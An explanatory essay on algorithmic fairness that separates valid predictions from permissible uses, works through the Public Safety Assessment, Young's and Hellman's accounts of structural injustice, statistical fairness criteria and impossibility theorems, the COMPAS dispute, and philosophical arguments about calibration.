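# Fairness criteria for predictive tools under structural bias, and when a valid prediction may be used

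## What is the difference between a valid prediction and a permissible use of it?

Courts, banks, employers and public agencies use statistical tools to predict what people will do, such as whether a defendant will return for trial, a borrower will repay, or an applicant will be good at the job. Analysts search records of past cases for features that correlated with the outcome, give each a weight, and apply the weights to new people. Officials and managers then use the results to distribute benefits and burdens. The study of when this is fair is called algorithmic fairness, and draws on computer science, law and philosophy. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness*, scholars in the field often talk past one another because they have not made clear what they think fairness requires.

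A valid prediction can be used in an impermissible way. A use is permissible if it is morally acceptable to take a given action towards people because of their scores. An accurate estimate that someone will probably default does not settle whether a bank may refuse the loan, and an accurate estimate that someone will probably be arrested again does not settle whether a judge may keep that person in jail.

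### Prediction, decision, action

The Public Safety Assessment (PSA), which the Laura and John Arnold Foundation developed in 2013, is a useful example because its workings are public. American judges use it when setting the conditions of an accused person's release before trial. *How the PSA Works*, published by Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research, the national initiative that supports the tool's users, explains the scoring. To rate the risk of a new arrest, the tool assigns points based on seven facts about a person, including age, pending charges, earlier convictions and recent missed court dates. A table converts the total to a scale from 1 to 6.

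The *target* of a tool is the outcome its makers built it to predict, here a new arrest during pretrial release, including an arrest by citation or summons. A *risk score* is the probability or rank the tool assigns to a person for that target, here a number from 1 to 6. The *base rate* is the share of a group for whom the target outcome occurs. In Albuquerque, police arrested 1,950 of 10,289 released felony defendants for a new crime before their cases ended, according to Grant County Beat's *Pretrial justice improvements working in New Mexico*, so the base rate was about 19%. Most of the new charges were for misdemeanors or fourth-degree felonies, the state's lowest felony grade.

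Severson, Ferguson and Goldberg (2025), in *Scaling Pretrial Risk Assessment*, compared scores with outcomes in 10,872 felony cases from two other New Mexico districts. In the lowest risk category, 92% of people got through the pretrial period without a new arrest or charge, compared with about 60% in the highest. The prediction for someone in the highest category therefore consists only of a roughly four-in-ten chance of a new arrest or charge.

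To get from there to a jail cell, somebody has to add a decision rule. Usually this is a threshold, a score above which the court treats people differently. Scantamburlo, Baumann and Heitz (2023), in *On Prediction-Modelers and Decision-Makers*, show with a loan why a threshold cannot come from the prediction alone. Let p be the probability that the applicant repays, α the bank's profit if she does, β its loss if she defaults, and γ what the bank could earn by putting the money elsewhere. Lending has an expected value of pα − (1 − p)β, so a bank that cares only about profit lends when

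p > (β + γ) / (α + β).

Suppose the bank earns 20 on a repaid loan, loses 80 on a default, and has no other use for the money. It should lend when p, the chance of repayment, is above 0.8. If a higher interest rate raises the profit to 40 without changing p, the cutoff falls to about 0.67. An applicant with a 0.7 chance of repaying now gets the loan, though the prediction about her is unchanged.

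The same calculation is harder for jail. Suppose a judge assigns harm B to one new arrest and harm H to holding a person until trial, and assumes that detention prevents the arrest. Detention then does less harm than release only when pB is greater than H. If p is 0.4, one new arrest would have to be more than two and a half times as bad as the detention. That is a demanding condition when the typical new charge is minor and the detained person is legally innocent. A judge might also reject the calculation altogether, on the ground that people have a right not to lose their liberty for what they may do later. Either way, the statistician has no special authority, because an accurate p does not measure how bad jail is.

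Courts must also decide what action a score should lead to. Early users of the PSA paired it with a matrix that turned each combination of scores and charges into a recommended decision. As the City of New Orleans described it, staff produce the scores, look up a risk level in the matrix, and read off a recommendation for release and supervision. In 2018 the tool's owners replaced the old matrix with one that links scores to levels of release and to services that help people get to court and stay out of trouble. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research's *Responsible Use of the PSA* urges courts to remove detention and money bail from their matrices, and holds that scores alone should not justify keeping anyone in jail. A high score that once counted towards holding a person can now count towards offering help, although the person's chance of rearrest on the day of the assessment is the same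 in both cases.

Scantamburlo and colleagues conclude from examples like these that a prediction model should not be called fair or unfair, because a prediction by itself changes nothing in the world. Only the whole system of prediction plus decision can be fair or unfair. They add that accuracy is the wrong standard for a decision, since there is no later fact for a decision to match. They seem right that most of the harm comes from decisions, but predictions and decisions are harder to separate in practice. Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research also advises courts not to print high scores in orange or red, because the colours can alarm the people who read them. If so, the way a prediction is presented already influences the decision. Some philosophers go further and argue that one person can wrong another merely by what he believes about her, a view that Scantamburlo and colleagues mention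 and set aside.

### Valid for what, and for whom

*Statistical validity* is the degree to which a tool's scores predict the target in the population where the tool is used. A tool can therefore be called valid only for a particular target and population.

Legislators and judges who worry about pretrial release mostly worry about crime, but nobody can observe all crime, so developers use arrests as the target instead. In *A Validity Perspective on Evaluating the Justified Use of Data-driven Decision-making Algorithms*, Coston, Kawakami and colleagues (2022) point out that a model can appear accurate at predicting rearrest but be quite inaccurate at predicting offending, given the evidence of racial disparities in arrests even for crimes that different groups commit at similar rates. They use "validity" in a wider sense than the one above, in which a tool is valid only if it captures what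 its designers meant it to capture. In that sense, a rearrest score that judges read as a crime score is invalid, whereas in the narrower sense it is valid for rearrest and the judges are misreading it. A claim that a tool "has been validated" usually has the narrower sense, so readers need to know which outcome the validators counted. *How Much Risk, and Risk of What?* (2026), which draws on more than 15,000 felony defendants in New Mexico, criticizes many studies of pretrial rearrest for combining serious felonies and petty misdemeanors into a single total.

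The population a tool is used on matters as much. The PSA's developers worked from about 750,000 cases in 300 jurisdictions and kept age at arrest as one of the factors. But Severson and colleagues report that an earlier check in Bernalillo County, which includes Albuquerque, found almost no correlation between the age factors and the outcomes they were meant to predict. The tool as a whole still had some predictive power there. Because of evidence like this, Advancing Pretrial Policy and Research tells courts in its *PSA Requirements* (2022) to validate the tool on their own cases and to repeat this every few years.

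The outcome is often visible only for some of the people the tool scores. Courts learn whether a defendant would avoid arrest only if they release him, and banks learn whether an applicant would repay only if they lend to him. Coston and colleagues describe a study of consumer lending in which differences in predictive performance between groups looked much smaller among approved borrowers than they were among all applicants. The New Mexico figures have a similar limit, since they leave out everyone who stayed in custody throughout the case. They also lack race and ethnicity for 64.6% of the sample, so Severson and colleagues could not test whether the scores work equally well across racial groups. The finding that the PSA predicts new arrests in those two districts is therefore good evidence about released defendants there as a group.

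Validity is still important, because if a score does not predict its target, the usual reason for acting on it disappears. Coston and colleagues treat validity as a precondition for asking about fairness at all. They say that justified use also requires, at a minimum, that the tool fits the values of the people it affects and that its results hold steady over time and across settings.

### Structural injustice

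The people in the records did not start from equal positions, and often no single person is to blame for that. The political philosopher Iris Marion Young (2003), in *Political Responsibility and Structural Injustice*, illustrates this with the story of Sandy, a single mother of two who works as a sales clerk in a suburban mall. A developer buys her building to turn it into condominiums. She looks for a flat near her job and finds almost none she can afford. An agent goes out of his way to help her. The waiting time for a housing subsidy is about two years. The only affordable flat is a long drive from work, so she spends her savings on a down payment for a car. She then learns that the landlord wants three months' rent as a deposit, and she now faces homelessness.

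Everyone in the story, including Sandy, follows the normal rules. Young still considers Sandy's situation an injustice rather than bad luck, because it predictably results from how people and institutions plan, finance, build and let housing. A sceptic could reply that a harm without a wrongdoer is only a misfortune. Young acknowledges that some will dispute her judgment but assumes it is correct, so the example works better as a clear statement of the idea than as a proof of it.

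Young (2005) later gives a more exact definition in *Responsibility and Global Justice*. She writes that structural injustice exists when the combined workings of institutions systematically threaten large categories of people with domination, or with losing the means to develop and use their abilities, while giving other people power or plenty. She distinguishes it from an individual's wrongful act and from deliberate repression by a state, and it can exist whether or not any individual intends it.

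Suppose Sandy's next landlord buys a tool that scores applicants for the risk of missed rent. Its inputs would include Sandy's empty savings account and new car payment. Both entries would be correct, and both might well predict missed rent.

### Two ways for injustice to enter the data

In *Big Data and Compounding Injustice*, the legal scholar Deborah Hellman (2020) distinguishes injustice that makes data false ("accuracy-affecting") from injustice that creates the unequal facts the data accurately record ("nonaccuracy-affecting"). The injustice may be structural in Young's sense or the act of one identifiable person.

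Hellman's first example of false data is an employer who wants to predict success at work and uses managers' performance reviews to measure it. If the managers mark down women and minority employees who do equally good work, the reviews understate how good those employees are. Arrest records can mislead too, because they depend on where police patrol as well as on what people do. Unjustly heavy policing of a neighbourhood therefore makes its residents look more criminal, relative to everyone else, than they are. Not all errors come from injustice, since it is hard to measure how good an employee is even in a firm with no prejudice. Hellman expects mistakes to remain after the injustice has gone, though they would fall less heavily on groups that were already worse off.

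Hellman illustrates her other category with pay. If discrimination in hiring is part of the reason African Americans disproportionately hold low-wage jobs, even fully accurate data on their earnings will reflect that discrimination. Similarly, if a state unjustly underfunds schools in poor districts, some children will actually be less prepared for college, and accurate data on their attainment will reflect that.

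Better measurement helps with the biased reviews. The employer can count sales or completed projects, or train the managers. But a less biased measure may be harder to predict. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy mentions the proposal to use arrests for violent crime instead of all arrests, on the theory that bias affects them less. Violent arrests, however, are rare and hard to predict. In Bernalillo County, Severson and colleagues report, the PSA scored 0.64 for new criminal activity in general and only 0.57 for violent activity, on a scale where 0.5 is no better than a coin toss and 1 is perfect.

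Measuring income more accurately does not change the applicant's low pay. A lender who audits every income figure will confirm that the applicant earns less and that people who earn less default more often.

Arrest data can fall on either side of Hellman's distinction, depending on what the tool is meant to predict. Arrests from an over-policed neighbourhood are a misleading measure of crime, but they are a correct record of arrests and will help to predict further arrests if the patrols continue. A developer can therefore answer the charge of bad data by relabelling the target from "reoffending" to "rearrest". The new label is more accurate, and the tool may now be statistically valid for its stated target, but the policing is as unjust as before and the residents still get the higher scores. The employer with the prejudiced managers could likewise say, correctly, that its tool predicts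 performance reviews.

Much of the public argument has been about error, including the 2016 dispute over COMPAS, another tool for predicting reoffending. Hellman expects injustice that makes data false to become less common as data collection improves, leaving accurate records of unequal lives. She proposes a principle against compounding earlier injustice, under which those records provide reasons against a decision but do not prohibit it. Others may think that a lender who reads a true income figure correctly has done nothing that needs defending. They disagree even when the target is clear, the data are correct and the scores predict well, so no further validation study could settle the matter. The remaining question is what else must be true before anyone may use a valid tool.

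## What do the statistical fairness criteria measure, and why do they conflict?

People commonly want a valid tool to work equally well for different groups, such as black and white defendants. "Equally well" has several definitions, and in most real populations a tool that satisfies one must violate another.

An auditor can check any of the criteria below with at most three facts about each person: the person's group, the tool's score or decision, and what later happened. Hardt, Price and Srebro (2016), in *Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning*, call such criteria "oblivious" because they don't depend on what a tool's inputs mean or how the tool combines them. This makes them practical, because the workings of many tools are secret.

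### Five criteria and one example

Suppose a tool scores 1,000 people in each of two groups, A and B, for the chance of a new arrest within two years. Everyone gets either 0.8 or 0.2. In group A, 500 people get each score. In group B, 200 people get 0.8 and 800 get 0.2. In both groups, 80% of the people who score 0.8 and 20% of the people who score 0.2 are arrested again within two years, so the scores match the actual rates exactly. A court flags everyone who scores 0.8 as high risk.

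| | Flagged, new arrest | Flagged, no new arrest | Not flagged, new arrest | Not flagged, no new arrest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 400 | 100 | 100 | 400 |
| Group B | 160 | 40 | 160 | 640 |

In all, 500 people in A and 320 in B have a new arrest, so the base rates are 50% and 32%.

In the formulas, G is the person's group and S is the score. Y is 1 if the person has the outcome, F is 1 if the tool flags the person, and each is 0 otherwise. P(Y = 1 | F = 1) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome.

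*Calibration within groups* requires that, for every score s and every group g,

P(Y = 1 | S = s, G = g) = s.

Calibration within groups requires that, in each group, a share s of the people with score s have the outcome. The example meets this requirement by construction. *Fair prediction with disparate impact* (Chouldechova, 2017) uses a weaker version, which requires only that the share be the same in each group, even if it doesn't equal s. This version suits tools whose scores are ranks from 1 to 10 rather than probabilities.

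*Predictive parity* requires that

P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = A) = P(Y = 1 | F = 1, G = B).

The positive predictive value (PPV) is the share of flagged people who have the outcome. It is 80% in both groups (400 out of 500 in group A and 160 out of 200 in group B). Chouldechova points out that calibration does not guarantee equal PPVs. For example, a court might use a tool with several scores and flag people who score 0.6 or 0.9. If half of A's flagged people score 0.9 but only a third of B's do, the PPVs are 75% and 70%, even though every score is calibrated.

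*Equalized odds* requires two equalities:

P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = A) = P(F = 1 | Y = 0, G = B)

P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = A) = P(F = 0 | Y = 1, G = B)

The first criterion requires equal false positive rates (FPR) across groups, where the FPR is the share of people without the outcome whom the tool flags. The FPR is 100 out of 500, or 20%, in group A and 40 out of 680, or 5.9%, in group B, so someone who will have no new arrest is more than three times as likely to be flagged in group A as in group B. The second criterion requires equal false negative rates (FNR), where the FNR is the share of people with the outcome whom the tool misses. The FNR is 100 out of 500, or 20%, in group A and 160 out of 320, or 50%, in group B. The tool in this example therefore meets neither criterion.

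The entry in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy misstates the denominator of the false positive rate. It divides the number of people wrongly flagged by the number the tool flags, which gives the false discovery rate, or 1 − PPV. That rate is 20% in both groups here, so a reader who used the entry's definition would find no disparity.

*Equal opportunity*, which Hardt and colleagues introduced, keeps only half of equalized odds. Let M be 1 for people who merit the favourable decision and D be 1 for people who receive it. Then

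P(D = 1 | M = 1, G = A) = P(D = 1 | M = 1, G = B).

Hardt and colleagues have cases like lending in mind, where the people who merit a loan are those who would repay it, and the same share of them should get one in each group. With a rearrest tool, the favourable decision is to go unflagged, and the people who merit it are those who will have no new arrest. Equal opportunity then requires the tool to wrongly flag the same share of these people in each group, which means equal false positive rates. In the example, 80% of them go unflagged in A and 94% in B. Hedden (2021), in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness*, gives "equal opportunity" as a name for equal false *negative* rates, which is right for lending but not for decisions about jail.

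*Equal selection rates*, also known as statistical parity or demographic parity, require that

P(F = 1 | G = A) = P(F = 1 | G = B).

Statistical parity requires a tool to flag the same share of each group. The tool here fails because it flags 50% of A and 20% of B. This criterion can be checked without knowing the outcomes, which is one reason it appears in many legal and professional frameworks, according to Bargh (2026), in *Unravelling the (In)compatibility of Statistical-Parity and Equalized-Odds*. But even a tool that never made a mistake would fail it whenever the groups' base rates differed.

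Hedden counts eleven such criteria, and researchers on educational and employment tests proposed some closely related ones between 1968 and 1971. Most of the debate has been over two families. Calibration and predictive parity compare outcomes across groups for people with the same score or flag, while equalized odds compares flags across groups for people with the same outcome. *Statistical and Structural Approaches to Algorithmic Fairness* (2026) calls the first family "sufficiency" and the second "separation", which are the common technical names. Miconi (2017), in *The impossibility of "fairness"*, describes the difference as one of viewpoint. A judge knows the flag and wants to know the chance of a new crime, while a defendant who will commit no crime wants to know the chance of being flagged.

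### The identity behind the conflict

Chouldechova showed that a single equation ties these quantities together. Take a group of N people with base rate p. Then pN people have the outcome, and the tool catches a share 1 − FNR of them, which makes pN(1 − FNR) true positives. True positives are a share PPV of everyone flagged, and false positives are the remaining 1 − PPV. There are therefore (1 − PPV)/PPV false positives for each true positive, or pN(1 − FNR)(1 − PPV)/PPV in total. Dividing by the (1 − p)N people who do not have the outcome gives the false positive rate:

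FPR = [p / (1 − p)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − FNR).

For group A this is 1 × 0.25 × 0.8 = 0.2. For group B it is 0.47 × 0.25 × 0.5 = 0.059. Both match the count.

Suppose a tool must have a predictive value of 80% in both groups and equal false negative rates. The last two factors are then the same for A and B, but the first is 1 in A and 0.47 in B, so the false positive rate in A must be about 2.1 times the rate in B. Better programming cannot change this, because the equation holds for any way of dividing people into flagged and unflagged.

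When base rates differ, the conflict can be avoided only if the right-hand side is zero. For a tool that correctly flags anyone, this means no false positives. Such a tool could still miss many people, so the usual summary, that the classifier must be "perfect", is slightly too strong for predictive parity alone.

Moving the threshold does not close the gap in error rates either. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) works through an example of a calibrated score for two groups with base rates of 50% and 30%, and the gap remains at every threshold.

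Equal selection rates conflict with equalized odds for a similar reason. The share of a group that the tool flags is p(1 − FNR) + (1 − p)FPR. If two groups have different base rates but the same error rates and the same share flagged, then 1 − FNR must equal FPR. The tool then flags people who will have a new arrest exactly as often as people who will not, so its flags carry no information about who will have one. *The Pokémon Theorem* (2026) proves the counterpart for a tool's input features. When base rates differ, removing group information from the features both overall and within each outcome class removes all predictive signal.

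### The theorem for scores

*Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores* (Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan, 2016) showed that the conflict arises even when no threshold turns scores into flags. The paper used average scores instead of error rates. *Balance for the negative class* holds if people without the outcome have the same average score in each group, and *balance for the positive class* holds if the same is true of people with the outcome. In the example, the average score among people without a new arrest is 0.32 in group A and 0.24 in group B. Among people with a new arrest, it is 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B.

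A theorem shows that scores can satisfy calibration within groups and both kinds of balance only if the groups have equal base rates or the available information allows perfect prediction.

The proof is short. Let x be the average score of people without the outcome and y the average score of people with it. Calibration makes the scores in a group add up to the number of people with the outcome, since 100 people at 0.8 contribute 80 points and 80 new arrests. Divided by the size of the group, this becomes

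(1 − p)x + py = p, or equivalently (1 − p)x = p(1 − y).

Balance means that x and y are the same in both groups. If the base rates differ, the same x and y must satisfy the equation for two different values of p, which is possible only if x = 0 and y = 1. Everyone without the outcome must then have a score of 0, and everyone with it a score of 1.

Neither exception helps much in court. Equal base rates make it possible to meet all three conditions but do not guarantee it. Giving everyone the base rate as a score would then meet all three, but that score could not distinguish higher-risk people from lower-risk people. Predictions of rearrest are far from perfect, as the New Mexico figures showed.

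Kleinberg and colleagues also proved that scores can come close to meeting all three conditions only if prediction is nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal. The proof makes no assumption about how anyone arrives at the scores, so courts would face the same limits if judges estimated risks by intuition instead.

Later work has mostly extended this result. Miconi adds the ratio of people flagged to people who have the outcome, which measures how harsh a tool is towards a group. If base rates differ between groups and the tool produces both false positives and false negatives, equalizing any one of this ratio, the error rates and the predictive values makes the other two differ. *The Pokémon Theorem* extends the analysis from particular combinations of criteria to every finite list of them.

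### The COMPAS dispute

The mathematicians were responding to a public argument over COMPAS, a risk tool that the company Northpointe sold to courts across the United States. The news organisation ProPublica published an investigation of it in May 2016. COMPAS scores are based on a questionnaire that covers matters such as earlier arrests, friends' and relatives' criminal behaviour, jobs, housing and drug use, but not race. *How We Analyzed the COMPAS Recidivism Algorithm* describes how ProPublica's reporters obtained the scores of people assessed in Broward County, Florida, in 2013 and 2014, matched them to court and jail records, and checked who had a new arrest within two years. Scores run from 1 to 10, and the reporters treated everyone above 4 ("medium" or "high" risk) as flagged.

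| | Black defendants | White defendants |
|---|---|---|
| People in the sample | 3,696 | 2,454 |
| New arrest within two years | 51% | 39% |
| Flagged | 59% | 35% |
| False positive rate | 44.9% (805 of 1,795) | 23.5% (349 of 1,488) |
| False negative rate | 28.0% (532 of 1,901) | 47.7% (461 of 966) |
| Positive predictive value | 63% (1,369 of 2,174) | 59% (505 of 854) |

Black defendants who were not rearrested were nearly twice as likely as their white counterparts to have been flagged. White defendants who were rearrested were far more likely than their black counterparts to have gone unflagged. ProPublica concluded that the tool was biased against black defendants.

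Northpointe replied that COMPAS was unbiased because a flag was about equally predictive for both races. ProPublica quotes the company as calling the error pattern "a natural consequence of using unbiased scoring rules" for groups with different distributions of scores. In September 2016, Flores, Bechtel and Lowenkamp defended the tool on similar grounds in *False Positives, False Negatives, and False Analyses*. In the low category, 29% of white and 35% of black defendants had a new arrest, compared with 53% and 56% in the medium category and 73% and 75% in the high category. Flores and his colleagues also objected that ProPublica had grouped medium scores with high ones, and had tested the tool on people awaiting trial although Northpointe designed the recidivism scales for people on probation or parole.

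The complaint about medium scores does not explain the unequal error rates. ProPublica's *Technical Response to Northpointe* reports that when only "high" scores count as a flag, black defendants with no new arrest are three times as likely as white ones to be flagged. Chouldechova found unequal error rates at every cutoff she examined. The complaint about the population is more serious, but it concerns whether Broward County should have used these scales before trial at all, and would be a criticism of the county as much as of ProPublica.

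Both sides' main figures were correct, but they measured different things. With base rates of 51% and 39%, equal predictive values imply unequal error rates, though the size of the gap depends on more than the base rates. In ProPublica's data, the false positive rate for black defendants is 1.9 times the rate for white defendants, and Chouldechova's identity splits this ratio into three factors. The difference in base rates contributes a factor of 1.63. The tool also flags a larger share of the black defendants who are later rearrested than of the white defendants who are, which contributes a factor of 1.38. Its slightly higher predictive value for black defendants reduces the ratio by a factor of 0.85. Northpointe was right that some gap was inevitable, but another cutoff or a more accurate tool could have changed its size.

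ProPublica also ran a regression that adjusted for age, sex, criminal history and whether the person went on to have a new arrest, and found black defendants still 45% more likely to get a higher score. This is weaker evidence of bias than it looks, because adjusting for the outcome does not remove the effect of base rates. In the invented example, people in group A have higher average scores than people in group B with the same outcome, even though every score is exactly right. COMPAS also uses information on jobs, housing and friends that the regression left out, and this information might differ between the groups and help to predict arrest.

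Some of the confusion came from mixing up denominators. In its reply to Northpointe, ProPublica wrote that "45 percent of black, higher risk defendants were misclassified", compared with 23% of white ones. Those figures are the shares of defendants with no new arrest whom the tool had rated higher risk. Among defendants rated higher risk, 37% of black and 41% of white defendants had no new arrest, so the tool did slightly worse for white defendants on the measure ProPublica described.

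According to *ProPublica's COMPAS Data Revisited* (2019), the dataset also contains too many people with a new arrest, which puts the overall two-year rearrest rate at 45.1% instead of about 36.2%. The true predictive values were therefore probably lower than 63% and 59%. ProPublica's central finding still holds because the false positive and false negative rates hardly change. Each is calculated only among people with the same outcome, so it does not depend on how many people had the other outcome.

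Arrests are also an incomplete record of crime. Chouldechova cites FBI statistics showing that police cleared 46% of violent crimes and 19.4% of property crimes in 2015. Some of the 805 "false positives" may have offended without getting caught, and if police catch offenders from one group more often, the comparison between groups is off by an unknown amount. *Causal Reasoning for Algorithmic Fairness* (Loftus, Russell and colleagues, 2018) points out that a tool can satisfy calibration or equalized odds and still pass on bias in the outcome data.

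Chouldechova also calculated the effect of unequal error rates when a flag brings a harsher penalty. If a flag adds t months to a sentence, black defendants who would have had no new arrest serve on average t × (0.449 − 0.235) months more than white defendants who would have had none. For a 12-month penalty, the difference is about two and a half months. If a flag brought help instead, black defendants in this group would receive more of it on average.

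### What it takes to equalize the error rates

A court that cares most about error rates can equalize them across groups if it gives up something else. Hardt and colleagues show how to do this without rebuilding the tool. The court sets a separate threshold for each group and, where that is not enough, decides some cases by lottery.

In the invented example, one way to equalize both error rates is for the court to flag about 338 of the 500 people in group A who have a score of 0.8, chosen at random. In group B, it flags all 200 people at 0.8 and about 65 of the 800 at 0.2, also at random. The false positive rate is then 13.5% in both groups and the false negative rate 46%. But 162 people in A with an 80% chance of a new arrest go unflagged, while 65 people in B with a 20% chance are flagged. The predictive value stays at 80% in A but drops to 65% in B, so a judge would need to know a person's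 group to interpret a flag.

Keeping the predictive values equal while also equalizing false positive rates can make a tool miss many more people in one group who go on to be arrested. Chouldechova calculated the effect in Broward County. If flags had to be as predictive for black defendants as for white ones, and the black false positive rate had to fall to the white level, the tool would fail to flag around 70% of the black defendants who went on to have a new arrest, up from 28%. She suggests that it may be better, at least in some cases, to let the predictive values differ, and notes that even a small difference leaves much more room to bring the error rates together.

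Hardt and colleagues used 301,536 American credit scores from 2003 to estimate how fairness criteria affect a lender's profit. They assumed that the lender breaks even on borrowers with an 82% chance of not defaulting, and compared its profit under several rules with the most it could earn by choosing the best threshold for each racial group. A single threshold for everyone gave 99.3% of that maximum, but black applicants who would not have defaulted were much less likely than others to qualify. Equal opportunity gave 92.8%, equalized odds 80.2% and equal selection rates 69.8%. Equalized odds reduced profit so much because the scores predicted default best for white applicants, and the rule requires the lender to judge everyone as inaccurately as the group for which the scores work worst. The percentages depend on the assumed break-even point and on a broad definition of default, which counted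 a missed debt on any account.

Hardt and colleagues see an advantage in requiring a lender to meet equal opportunity. Poor predictions about a small group then cost the lender money, which gives it a reason to collect better data. Under a single threshold, poor predictions hurt the applicants instead, and they cannot improve the tool.

"Equality of Opportunity in Supervised Learning" proposes equalized odds as a fairness criterion but does not claim that meeting it proves a tool fair. The paper uses two imaginary loan cases to show the limits of such criteria. In one, the most accurate score draws on something like a great-great-grandfather's profession, which predicts repayment only because it reveals the applicant's race. In the other, the most accurate score is the applicant's wealth, which differs by race and directly determines the chance of repayment. Group, score and outcome have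 the same joint distribution in both cases. Both scores fail equalized odds, although a given score corresponds to the same chance of repayment in every group. Many people would call the first case racial profiling and the second ordinary lending, but no criterion that uses only group, score and outcome can tell them apart.

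## Which of these criteria, if any, does fairness require?

The impossibility theorems show that a tool usually cannot meet all the criteria at once. This is a moral dilemma only if fairness requires the criteria that conflict. If fairness required calibration but nothing about error rates, a calibrated tool with unequal false positive rates would not be unfair for that reason. Philosophers have mostly tested the criteria by looking for a plainly fair tool that violates one of them, because a single such case shows that fairness does not require that criterion.

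### Coins in two rooms

Hedden's *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* uses one case to argue against ten of its eleven criteria. Everyone in a population gets a coin at random. The coins are weighted differently, and each is labeled with its true chance of landing heads. People are then randomly assigned to room A or room B. An algorithm takes the number on each person's coin as their risk score and predicts heads if it is above 0.5.

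In room A, 12 people have coins labeled 0.75 and 8 have coins labeled 0.125. In room B, 10 people have coins labeled 0.6 and 10 have coins labeled 0.4. Suppose the coins land heads exactly as often as the labels imply. Then 10 of the 20 people in each room get heads, so the base rates are equal.

| | Room A | Room B |
|---|---|---|
| False positive rate | 30% (3 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
| False negative rate | 10% (1 of 10) | 40% (4 of 10) |
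| Positive predictive value | 75% (9 of 12) | 60% (6 of 10) |
| Share predicted to get heads | 60% (12 of 20) | 50% (10 of 20) |
| Average score of people who get heads | 0.69 | 0.52 |
| Average score of people who get tails | 0.31 | 0.48 |

Of the criteria on Hedden's list, the algorithm meets only calibration within groups. It fails all the others, including equalized odds, predictive parity, equal selection rates and both kinds of balance. Yet it does not use room membership, the labels are not a proxy for the rooms, and no other algorithm could predict better. Hedden concludes that the algorithm is perfectly fair, and therefore that fairness does not require any of the criteria it fails. By unfairness he means unfairness to an individual because of their membership in a group, which here is a room.

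The failures arise because most people in room A have coins that are easy to predict, while everyone in room B has a coin close to even. Any predictor that reports the true chances will therefore make more mistakes in room B. The conflict in the theorems is not the source of these failures, since the base rates are equal.

Hedden answers the objection that nothing can be unfair where nobody acts on the predictions. He says we could add prizes and penalties that depend on the predictions, and still nobody would fare worse because of the room they were in. He also replaces the coins with real histories, using any well-calibrated predictor of reoffending or default, even one that relies on records shaped by injustice. If people go into the two rooms at random, error rates may again differ between the rooms, but the predictor is not unfair to anyone for being in room B.

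Viganò, Hertweck, Heitz and Loi reply in *People Are Not Coins* (2022) that each label in the example gives a coin's own chance of landing heads, whereas a real tool infers one person's risk from other people's records. They think criteria such as equalized odds apply only when a tool infers something about one individual from data about others. Fleisher, in *Algorithmic Fairness Criteria as Evidence*, shows how to repair the example by supposing that the coins come from factory runs, that all coins in a run are weighted alike, and that the labels depend on how earlier coins from the same run landed. The algorithm then infers one coin's behaviour from that of others, and the numbers in the table stay the same.

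That repair answers the objection as stated, but people differ from coins in another way. A room does not influence the coins inside it, while race can influence where people live, what work they find and how often the police stop them. Hedden acknowledges this and correctly says that one case is enough for his purpose. But the case supports only the narrow conclusion that unequal error rates do not amount to unfairness by themselves. They might still accompany unfairness whenever group membership has shaped the evidence.

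### What calibration guarantees

The coin case doesn't support calibration as a requirement of fairness, because an algorithm that reports true chances is always calibrated. Hedden argues for calibration because without it the same score would be evidence of different risks in different groups. Long (2020), in *Fairness in machine learning*, compares miscalibration to using the wrong threshold for a group. Suppose a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance of rearrest among white defendants and a 60% chance among black defendants. A court that detains everyone with a score of 0.8 would detain black defendants at a lower level of risk than white defendants.

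Calibration can require a tool to use group membership. Suppose the coins have no labels, but everyone knows that all the coins in room A land heads 10% of the time and all those in room B 30% of the time. The only way to give calibrated scores is to base them on the room. If the groups were races instead of rooms, the tool would have to use race. Hedden is inclined to accept this and give up the rule that a fair tool must ignore group membership.

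Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, argues that calibration does not make scores "mean the same thing" for people from different groups, though its defenders often say it does. A person belongs to many groups, and a tool may be calibrated across some of them and not others. In Hu's example, eight groups of equal size all have a score of 8 out of 10.

| Race | Age | Sex | Share with the outcome |
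|---|---|---|---|
| Black | 35 | Male | 80% |
| Black | 35 | Female | 80% |
| Black | 20 | Male | 100% |
| Black | 20 | Female | 60% |
| White | 35 | Male | 100% |
| White | 35 | Female | 60% |
| White | 20 | Male | 90% |
| White | 20 | Female | 70% |

The average is 80% for black people, white people, 35-year-olds and 20-year-olds, so the score is calibrated by race and by age. It is not calibrated by sex, since the average is 92.5% for men and 67.5% for women. Emily is a 20-year-old white woman. Her chance of the outcome is 80% based on her race or her age alone, 67.5% based on her sex alone, and 70% based on all three. Calibration by race does not determine which of these figures a judge should use for Emily.

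Statisticians call this the reference class problem. Adding more groups to the calibration test reduces the problem but does not remove it, because only a perfect predictor can be calibrated in every group. For any other predictor, one could define a group of only the people it got wrong. Hu adds that someone who knew the right group for each person could look up that group's rate directly and would not need calibration as a safeguard.

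Hu allows that calibration may matter for some other reason. A judge who knows only a defendant's score and race is still better off if race makes no difference to what the score indicates. But calibration by race is not enough for a court to tell Emily that her score is right for her.

Kasper Lippert-Rasmussen, a philosopher of discrimination, denies that fairness requires calibration. In *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, he uses ordinary hiring as a counterexample, since people do not usually think that hiring is unfairly biased simply because the employer's assessments lack calibration. This appeal to common opinion is fairly weak, because few employers check how well their assessments predict performance in each group, and people might object if they saw the figures.

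Hu discusses Benjamin Eva's example of an insurer that scores drivers only by their credit. Good credit gets a score of 5% and bad credit a score of 10%. Old drivers with good credit have accidents 2.5% of the time and those with bad credit 5%, while young drivers have accidents 3.75% of the time whatever their credit. The same score therefore indicates different risks for old and young drivers. But both age groups have the same average score and the same average accident rate, so Eva judges the tool fair to both. Hu disagrees, and seems right to, because young drivers with bad credit get twice the score of other young drivers although they are no more dangerous. The equal averages between age groups do not make up for this.

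Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement?*, argue that fairness requires calibration for some uses of a score but not others. They equate unfairness with discrimination, as Lippert-Rasmussen defines it. Under that definition, a practice that doesn't come from animosity or a belief in someone's inferiority is discriminatory only if it makes a socially important group worse off relative to others.

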